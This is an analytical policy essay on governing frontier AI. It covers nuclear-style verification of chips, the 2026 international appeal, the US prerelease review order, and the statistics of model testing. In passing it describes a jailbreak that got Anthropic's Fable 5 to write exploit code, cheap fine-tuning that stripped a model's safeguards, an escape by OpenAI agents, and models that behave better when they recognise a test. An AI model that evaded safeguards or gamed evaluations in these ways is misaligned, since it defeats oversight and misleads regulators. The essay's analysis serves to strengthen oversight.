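| What they count | Closest nuclear equivalent | How they might count it | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
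| Advanced chips | Machines that enrich uranium | Serial numbers and a register of owners | Smuggled chips, or chips from producers outside the agreement |
| Computing power used for training | The work of enrichment | Usage reports and remote checks | Training split among several sites |
| Trained models | The enriched uranium | No reliable method | Copies, stolen weights and modified versions |

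Chips are the easiest part of AI development to track. Belfield estimates that the most advanced AI chips make up only about one in 400,000 of all chips, and that a useful register could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each chip would have its own identity number, and the last holder of a missing chip would be responsible for it.

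Inspectors could detect a large diversion of chips without checking every one. Suppose a data centre has registered 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1,000 of them. If inspectors check 300 registered chips at random, the chance that all 300 are still there is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so they would catch the diversion about 95% of the time. But if the operator had moved only 100 chips, the same check would catch it only about a quarter of the time.

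Some chips may never appear in the register. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips.

It is harder to say how many chips are dangerous, because there is no AI equivalent of 8 kg of plutonium. Belfield describes 10<sup>26</sup> calculations as the usual threshold at which governments give a training run more scrutiny. But a developer can reach that number quickly with many chips or slowly with a few. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second, roughly what an H100 manages in training, the developer needs:

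| Length of training | Chips needed for 10<sup>26</sup> calculations |
|---|---|
| One month | About 96,000 |
| Three months | About 32,000 |
| One year | About 8,000 |

The smuggled chips would need about a year and a half to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but less than two months to perform 10<sup>25</sup>, the threshold above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The agency would also have to keep revising its figures as chips and training methods improve, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes very little.

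Trained models are the hardest to count. Stealing plutonium depletes the store, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Changing a model can also be extremely cheap. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards for less than $0.20 by training it on ten examples, a job too small for inspectors of large data centres to notice.

Gomes would therefore put some controls in the chips themselves. A chip could keep a certified record of the training it performs and limit how much uncertified work it does. Older chips lack these features, and an owner with physical access may find a way around them. The approach also does little to control small models on ordinary computers.

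### What an inspector could see

Much of the early checking could be done remotely. Belfield describes a test in which the auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy with a secret training run may fail to answer in time, and the auditor learns nothing about what it is computing. The speed of a reply can also show roughly where a chip is. Belfield estimates that moving a chip from Europe to China would add a few microseconds of delay, but this is too low. Even at the speed of light, a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Berlin to Beijing and back, so the move should be much easier to detect than Belfield suggests.

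Inspectors could later visit data centres and check a few random racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. These visits would reveal fewer secrets than a search of the developer's code or weights, but they would also reveal little about whether the model was dangerous. Determining that would require testing the model itself, so nuclear-style inspection cannot replace the work of institutes such as CAISI and UK AISI.

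Hidden sites are another problem that AI would share with nuclear weapons. Belfield expects a single frontier training run to need as much as 5 gigawatts of electricity by 2030, the output of the largest nuclear power stations. A building that uses that much power would be hard to hide from satellites, but smaller sites are easier to hide.

The chemical weapons treaty has a stronger tool for suspicious sites than the Statute does. Any member can ask for a "challenge inspection" of another, with as little as 12 hours' notice. The accused country may not refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the 41-member council can stop the inspection. No country requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, partly because an accusation that proved false would have embarrassed the accuser.

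The biological weapons treaty, which has no inspectors, shows how much a country can hide. Wasil and colleagues describe a Soviet programme that ran from 1973 to 1991, employed more than 50,000 people and produced large amounts of anthrax and smallpox. Western governments learned its scale only from defectors. Even imperfect inspection would have made a programme of that size much harder to conceal.

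### What members would gain

The IAEA helps its members with nuclear power and with other work such as cancer treatment and pest control. Belfield wants the AI agency, like the IAEA, to spread the benefits of the technology as well as control the risks. For frontier models, it might share computing resources or train experts in countries that have few of their own.

Access to chips is the larger incentive. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, a bargain over chip imports, would have the same role as the NPT, which restricts nuclear exports to countries without safeguards. Belfield argues that a country cannot escape this pressure by stockpiling chips, because developers need each new generation to stay competitive.

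Belfield admits that the agreement could provoke the same resentment as the NPT, by dividing the world into countries that are allowed to have a dangerous technology and countries that are not. Large chip buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might object to losing access. The agreement would also encourage smuggling and rival chip industries, though Belfield points out that existing American export controls already do both.

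The NPT's exemption for the leading powers is the part of its bargain that least suits AI. According to 2025 figures that Gomes cites, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%. If an AI treaty exempted both countries, its inspectors would see only about a tenth of the world's capacity. Nuclear inspectors can do useful work despite the exemption because their main task is to stop new countries from getting the bomb, but an AI agency would have to inspect the countries that already lead.

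Belfield nevertheless thinks an agency of US allies without China is the most likely outcome, because of general US-China hostility, China's objections to the chip controls and the danger of espionage. Such an agency could still inspect most of the world's computing power if the United States agreed.

### Who would enforce the rules

An AI agency that copied the IAEA would send its hardest cases to the Security Council, where the United States and China could each use a veto to protect itself or an ally. Syria, for example, joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons. The treaty's members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russian vetoes in the Security Council helped it avoid heavier penalties.

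A direct agreement between the two leading powers would avoid the Security Council, but it would depend on relations between them. Under the START treaties, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces. Russia halted the inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the next year over Western support for Ukraine. The last of these treaties expired in February 2026.

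The default penalties that Trager and colleagues suggest would work much like the UN's snapback sanctions on Iran. They would suit chip sales, since the exporting countries could act without the Security Council. But no voting rule can make the United States withhold its own companies' chips from its own laboratories. An agency could expose an American or Chinese violation, but any consequences would depend on public opinion and the other great power.

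### Three criticisms of the analogy

Guterres and others proposed an IAEA for AI in 2023. Belfield answers critics' objections that governments did not agree on the danger, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA itself had failed.

Belfield argued in 2024 that the main governments already agreed that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models would supply the missing evidence of the danger. Evidence has since emerged, including the Hugging Face incident, and it persuaded more than 20 countries to call for international control. The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about incidents, but neither has accepted outside inspection. More evidence may therefore increase concern without leading governments to create an agency.

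On software, Belfield argues that training still needs enormous amounts of hardware and electricity, which inspectors can find. This argument is persuasive for training the largest models, but much less so once the weights exist. Belfield also concedes that the case for these institutions would weaken if developers found ways to train powerful models with less computing power or across many sites.

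The IAEA's record is better than claims of its failure suggest. Belfield cites assessments that it has done well at building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. Of the countries that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons, only North Korea has since tested one, after announcing its withdrawal in 2003. Inspections are only part of the reason, because American security guarantees and export controls also discouraged countries from building bombs.

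Time may be a more serious problem than any of these. Belfield suggests five steps towards the agency: national institutes test new models, work more closely together, agree on safeguards at AI summits, monitor compliance, and finally try inspecting data centres. He takes comfort from the IAEA's gradual growth. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement for inspections under the NPT came in the early 1970s. But by Belfield's estimate, a new generation of frontier models appears every one to two years. If an AI agency developed as slowly as the IAEA, seven or more generations might appear before it had full powers of inspection. By late 2026 only the first two steps were clearly under way.

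Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Many of the works on institutions discuss the IAEA, and most of those stress its limits. Besides the criticisms that Belfield answers, they mention the speed of AI development and the large role of private companies. One exception argues that checking AI could become about as manageable as checking nuclear weapons, if inspectors focus on chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

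Hatz concludes that comparing AI with nuclear technology remains useful even where the two differ, because it provides a vocabulary for thinking about rivalry, helps people avoid ideas that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they do not show that an IAEA for AI would work. The selection of works also favours the analogy, because Hatz left out works that made no recommendations and works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth.

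### Who wants such a body

On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched an appeal for international control of frontier AI. Støre compared the institution he had in mind to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

Published counts of the countries that signed the appeal differ. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories. Two are from Finland and one, Ursula von der Leyen, signed for the European Commission, so the original appeal represented 20 countries. It stayed open for others to join. A day later, the Dutch government's version listed 21 countries and the Commission, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). By 25 September the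 total was 26 countries, according to *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (Perspektif, 2026).

The appeal is more cautious than the comparison with the IAEA suggests. It only asks UN members to "explore" an institution that could "enable verification", and it does not mention inspectors or penalties. It asks companies to make testing before release "mandatory" in their own safety protocols, but does not ask governments to pass a law. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds.

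Some governments missing from the original list, such as Britain and France, have their own plans. Stanciuc reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies.

The American government is the main obstacle. Two days before the appeal, President Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI.

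António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the September appeal and set his own deadline at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados co-hosted in Bridgetown. On 23 November he asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). At the end of the summit he made a softer request, calling on governments to "begin discussions" on it, as dpa-AFX reported in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to press for the framework.

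The speakers in Bridgetown also disagreed about what to emphasise. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that only governments willing to regulate could restrain the concentration of power in AI. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety work, but wanted the technology to spread more quickly, especially to poorer countries.

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, proposed a way to put pressure on AI companies without inspectors or a Security Council vote. He said in a video message that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a separate document, the Paris Call for AI Security, and that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in members' markets. Europe could impose this condition without American consent, but its governments would have to decide what a developer must prove before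 a sale and whether they were willing to go without the models of a company that refused.

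## How licensing and prerelease review work

Macron's condition on sales would need someone to check developers' claims, and a rule for what happens when the evidence is unclear. Governments can do this in several ways, ranging from letting a developer publish its safety plan and release its model whenever it likes, to requiring a licence before it trains the model.

### Six steps, from disclosure to a licence to develop

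| Step | Who decides on release | Who has to prove what | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure: the developer publishes its safety plan and test results | The developer | Nobody has to prove the model safe; critics must find the faults | A fine for publishing nothing, or something false |
| Notification: the developer tells an authority about a new model or a serious incident | The developer | The authority must find a reason to step in | A fine for silence |
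| Prerelease access: outside testers examine the model | The developer | The testers must find a problem | A report, which the developer may ignore |
| Required audit: an outside firm checks the developer against a standard | The developer, unless the law ties release to a pass | The developer must satisfy the auditor | A bad report and perhaps a fine |
| Approval before release | The authority | The developer must show that the model is safe enough | No release |
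| Licence to develop | The authority, before training | The developer must show that it can handle dangerous work | No training; the authority can revoke a licence |

The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive. Suppose government testers spend 30 days on a model and suspect, but cannot show, that it could help criminals break into banks. If the law gives the testers only access to the model, the developer may release it because they have not proved their suspicion. If the law requires approval, the developer cannot release the model without first showing that it is safe.

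An authority must decide whether to grant a licence to develop before there is a model to test, so it can judge only the developer's security, staff and plans, much as American regulators do before anyone builds a nuclear reactor. But a licence covers dangers that a prerelease check would come too late to prevent, such as the theft of a model's weights or an escape like that of OpenAI's agents in July.

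A government can make most of these steps voluntary or compulsory. It can also add a power to withdraw a model after release, but it would normally have to explain why a product already on sale should be withdrawn.

### Rules in Europe, California and New York

The main American and European rules for frontier models are relatively light. China requires a generative model to be listed in a public registry before launch, which is closer to an approval system, although China's tests are largely about political content.

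| Rule | Models or developers covered | Duties before or at release | Duties afterwards | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10<sup>25</sup> training calculations | Notify the European Commission; test the model and reduce serious risks | Report serious incidents without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
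| California's frontier AI law | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> calculations; heavier duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | Publish a safety framework | Report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

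None of these laws makes a developer wait for permission. The EU comes closest to sharing the decision. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold. If the developer thinks the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, it must make that case. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

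The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would not have needed approval before release, but the state could have sued them for releasing such a model. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

No single federal law covers AI in the United States, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). The federal government relies on an executive order for prerelease review.

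### Executive order 14409 and the August framework

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026. It belongs at the third step, prerelease access, and is voluntary. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, uses a classified benchmark of what models can do in cyberattacks to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". The order contains no equivalent test for biological weapons or loss of control.

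Under Trump's AI executive order, a developer may ask whether its model is covered and then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", rather than before public release. The government helps choose these partners. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* does not clearly distinguish the two releases. It also reports that an earlier draft, which the White House scrapped in May, proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. Under section 3(c), the final order does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

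CAISI, the US institute that already tests frontier models, does not appear in the order. Its parent, the Commerce Department, has only a consulting role. A foreign institute that wants to compare test results may therefore find that an intelligence agency holds the important ones.

Officials had 60 days to work out the details. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that they met the deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The officials decided not to publish the finished framework. Forlini (2026) reported that only companies that might take part would know the details. The companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026).

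The best account of the framework's contents comes from people who briefed Axios on that meeting for its *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30 days, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs who uses it, and even the developer's employees have limited access. Officials from several agencies take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit near-final versions, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems found.

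The framework excludes open models, which is an odd gap in a safety review because nobody can recall one after its release. The exclusion did not reassure open-source developers, who were largely left out of the preview. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the text published. Large companies that have read the rules can prepare for them, while smaller rivals have to guess what the rules are.

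On 13 October, the White House still had not published the terms of its de facto licensing system for AI models. That day, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* whether the terms allow a company to share models with foreign governments. If they do not, an international testing body could lose prerelease access to most frontier models.

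The most visible change since October concerns audits. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls and outside checks. On 3 December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An independent committee of each company's board will aim to review compliance by the same January date. These promises bring the companies closer to the fourth step, but each company is due to hire its auditor before it has to set the standards the auditor will check.

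### The Fable 5 shutdown

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a very different power when it issued a directive to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Before the launch, US government testers, UK AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

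Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Sexton (2026) writes in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the report reached officials who had taken no part in the earlier testing.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The letter gave no specific evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

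Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable's users regained access on 1 July. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "a license is no longer required" to export the models or give foreigners access to them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. So the United States required a licence in the strict sense for 18 days, although only for foreigners' access.

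According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier before the redeployment. The classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside its testers and a large amount of computing power.

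Anthropic disputes that the jailbreak was dangerous. It says every model it tried could write the same demonstration code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese developer's Kimi K2.7. If so, shutting down Fable 5 took no capability away from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government has not published evidence against it.

The episode also exposed a weakness of voluntary review. Anthropic had let the government test the model before release, but the testing gave the company no clearance it could rely on, and one report from a competitor outweighed months of cooperation. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to make such decisions more consistent. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps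 with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. An international body could adopt a scale like this more quickly than a full safety test, because governments could use the same scores even if they disagreed about when to act.

### Is the voluntary system licensing in practice?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government now controls releases without a law allowing it to. The left-leaning think tank accepts that no single step amounts to licensing, but thinks the steps together do. After the export controls on Anthropic, every developer knew what could happen to a company that displeased the White House.

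The best evidence for calling the order a licensing regime in disguise is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI launched the model only to a small group of partners. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it instead of the open launch OpenAI had planned. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also described the order as disguised licensing, before the green light.

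The Center worries most that a president could abuse secret rules by delaying a critic's model while approving a competitor's, or by giving one political party early access before an election. It accepts that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate. It proposes a law that would let the president restrict a model temporarily but would require disclosure and let courts review the decision.

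Nobody seems to have answered the Center directly, but Just Security had argued before the Fable directive that the president could not lawfully create a licensing system without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. That protects companies less than it seems to, because the Commerce Department used its existing powers over exports, and Anthropic complied instead of testing them in court. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, instead describes the framework as having no enforceable penalty, with companies officially risking only their reputations.

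Liu describes the order correctly, but the Center describes a developer's incentives better. Still, "licensing" is too strong a word. Anthropic released Fable 5 without asking for approval, and a developer of open models has no process to go through. A proper licensing system would also give a company published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, and the present arrangement offers few of these protections even though it has some of the force of licensing.

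### Drugs: what deadlines do to a review

People who want AI systems approved before release usually take drug regulation as their model. In the United States, a company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within about 12 months of an application, or 8 for those it considers a priority.

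More staff apparently made US drug review much faster without making it much worse. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting review deadlines. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the US Government Accountability Office. The office also found that the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1% to 3.5%.

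Deadlines may still make drug review less reliable. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, reviewers tend to approve drugs when they run out of time.

Under a riskier rule that lasted until 1962, a new American drug could go on sale if the FDA did not object within 60 days. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the drug off the market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies in other countries. Congress then changed the law so that the FDA's silence no longer counted as approval.

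Even the FDA's faster reviews would be slow for AI, where a model can fall behind its rivals within months. Drug companies also spend years before the review on trials that measure what the drug does to patients. Testers of a frontier model have no equivalent evidence and mostly have to work out for themselves what to look for.

### Aircraft: when the reviewer depends on the maker

The FAA must certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it, but it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees know the design better than anyone in government, and the agency could not afford to replace them.

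The Boeing 737 MAX shows how prerelease review can fail. The plane had software called MCAS that could push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more power and let it act in more situations. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS, deceiving the staff who decided what training airlines must provide. The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. Two 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

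Approval can become a reason to keep trusting a product despite new evidence against it, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the flaw in the plane's software could cause about 15 more over the life of the fleet unless Boeing fixed it, yet it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. China grounded them after the second crash, and the FAA followed two days later.

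AI reviewers could depend on developers in a similar way. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, and Anthropic has offered to lend the government staff and computing power. This help is useful, but testers need enough expertise of their own to notice when a developer leaves something out.

Before the crashes, European regulators had largely relied on the FAA's certificate for the MAX, because the two sides recognise each other's work. Mutual recognition avoids a second review, but one agency's mistake can then spread to every country that accepts its certificate. After the crashes, the European regulators insisted on their own examination before they let the MAX return in January 2021. An AI body could have a second institute repeat a sample of the tests behind each approval.

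### Cars: two systems for the same product

The United States does not vet cars for safety before sale, although Sexton includes them among the products that the country vets. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the government buys some from dealers to test them. If a car fails, the maker has to recall it. In Europe, a designated laboratory tests each type of car, and a national authority must approve it before sale. Dozens of countries accept one another's approvals for parts such as brakes and lights.

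A simple comparison of death rates can't show which system saves more lives. In 2023 Americans died on the roads at more than twice the EU's rate per head, but they also drive more, often in heavier vehicles. Self-certification lets a new car reach buyers without waiting for an official, and it works because the government can test the car later and force a recall. That makes it worth considering for closed AI models, which developers can withdraw, but not for open weights, which can't be recalled once people have downloaded them.

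Prerelease approval did not stop Volkswagen from cheating on emissions tests. The company fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised a test and cut pollution only while the test was running. The cars passed in Europe and in the United States, which requires an emissions certificate before sale. Researchers exposed the cheating by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. An AI model that behaved better whenever it recognised a test could pass a review in the same way, so testers would also have to monitor models after release.

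### When the test is wrong

Even an honest and competent review makes mistakes. Suppose it covers 20 new models, 2 of which are dangerous, and it catches 80% of dangerous models but fails 10% of harmless ones. On average, it stops 1.6 dangerous models (2 × 0.8), misses 0.4 and blocks 1.8 harmless ones (18 × 0.1).

More than half of the blocked models are therefore harmless. The review still helps, because a model that passes has about a 2.4% chance of being dangerous (0.4 out of 16.6), compared with 10% before the test. But if the errors are independent, there is a 36% chance that at least one of the two dangerous models passes.

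Changing one or two of the assumptions changes the result considerably:

| Situation | Dangerous models stopped | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Only 1 model in 100 is dangerous | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1.98 |
| Stricter pass mark: catches 95%, wrongly fails 30% | 1.9 | 0.1 | 5.4 |
| Better test: catches 95%, wrongly fails 5% | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
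| Models hide what they can do: catches 40%, wrongly fails 10% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Developers may resubmit a failed model once, unchanged | 1.28 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

A stricter pass mark blocks more dangerous models, but also many more harmless ones. A better test blocks more of the dangerous models and fewer of the harmless ones. Retesting lets most of the wrongly blocked harmless models pass, but it also gives dangerous models another chance to pass. A reviewer should therefore ask what the developer has changed before agreeing to retest a model.

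Whether the review is worth having also depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the share of models that are dangerous, *s* the share of those that the test catches, and *f* the share of harmless models that it wrongly fails. If a dangerous release does harm *D*, blocking a harmless model costs *B*, and each review costs *c* (including the delay), the review is worthwhile when:

*psD* > (1 − *p*)*fB* + *c*

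In the original example, this condition becomes 0.08*D* > 0.09*B* + *c*. Ignoring the cost of the review, a dangerous release must do more than 1.125 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked one for the review to be worthwhile. If only 1 model in 100 is dangerous, it must do over 12 times as much. A successful attack on a power grid would easily exceed either threshold if wrongly blocking a model meant a month's delay. But if anyone can do the same damage with an older model, *D* is close to zero and blocking the new one achieves almost nothing. This is essentially Anthropic's complaint about the Fable directive.

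A short block on a release does much less harm than a permanent one, which supports Sexton's advice that such blocks should have time limits and be as reversible as possible.

### Proposals for mandatory vetting

Sexton wants Congress to require an independent evaluation of every frontier model and ban the release of any model that fails. Trusted operators of critical infrastructure would get access first, and checks would continue after release. He considers two possible reviewers, CAISI and private auditors licensed by the government. CAISI would have a clear legal role and easier access to classified intelligence, but a president could interfere with it. Private auditors would be further from politics but would depend on fees from the developers they judge.

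Either choice would need a stronger CAISI, and Sexton proposes a budget of at least $100 million a year. If CAISI spent its entire budget on 20 reviews a year, that would provide at least $5 million for each, compared with $750,000 under the present budget. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the government is already building another necessary part, a benchmark for detecting dangerous models, under the same order that rejects licensing.

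A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would make the order's voluntary review mandatory. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models and information about training and safety tests, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally deploy the model only after following the NSA's recommendations.

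The company could also deploy the model if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from an agency that never decides, but it brings back the weakness in the old drug law. If several large models arrived at once, the NSA might not finish its reviews, and the least-examined model could go on sale because time had run out. A safer version would let a court extend the review for a stated reason.

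Anthropic, Amodei's company, also wants the government to have the power to block releases. It said so in its statement criticising the Fable directive, but asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It later added that the rules should apply equally to all frontier developers. A leading company can afford such a review more easily than a new competitor can, so Anthropic's support does not show that the burden is reasonable.

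Other groups prefer powers that stop short of requiring approval for every model. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants audits of all frontier developers (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

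November's elections improved the chances of a binding law, but not enough to make one likely soon. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and some Republicans support rules for frontier models. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain, because Trump still has to sign it. Overriding a veto would take every Democrat, 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans if all members voted, based on Lau and colleagues' seat counts.

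## The case for voluntary standards, and the replies

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to President Trump, said that future AI models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug". Other officials quickly played down the idea, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). Hassett then told CNBC that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs". In July the departing White House AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, also ruled out formal licensing, as PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reported.

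Libertarian writers, lawyers and economists have argued for voluntary standards since at least 2023. Most of their arguments are against licensing, so someone could accept all of them and still want a law requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

### The science of testing

Drug regulators know roughly which harms to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have spent decades measuring how often and how severely. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, list such knowledge among the conditions for workable FDA-style approval, and doubt that frontier AI meets them yet. Regulators also need a product they can identify. A molecule stays the same after approval, but a customer can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new model that needs its own review.

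AI testers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which they try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests banks faced before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices, and red-teamers likewise look mainly for dangers they have already imagined.

Guha and colleagues (2023) raised a related objection in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. Experts have not agreed how to measure qualities such as trustworthiness, which causes problems for disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the 80,000 Hours podcast he feared that "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic". A law that named a poor test could do that, because developers would train their models to pass it.

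But regulators began approving drugs before the science was finished. Carpenter and Ezell describe how the FDA's standards developed alongside methods for running trials. The power to refuse a drug also improves the evidence, because companies test more when the regulator demands more proof than they would demand of themselves. In a purely voluntary system, a company that gets a worrying result has a commercial reason to stop testing. Carpenter and Ezell say that AI could meet their conditions later.

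Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, wants developers to convince a federal regulator that a model is safe before they release it. He said in October that drug companies do about $1 billion worth of work to persuade the FDA, and that a similar process "seems like the very least we should have for AI", according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*. But nobody yet knows which tests AI developers should run to show that a model is safe.

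Tests for AI models are still immature, which is a good reason to keep pass marks out of the law, especially for loss of human control, where researchers still disagree about what to measure. This is a weaker objection to rules on cyberattacks, since the US government already uses a benchmark to decide which models to examine. The immaturity of the tests is also a reason to require developers to hand over their results, because regulators need those results to improve the tests.

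### Whether the law can keep up

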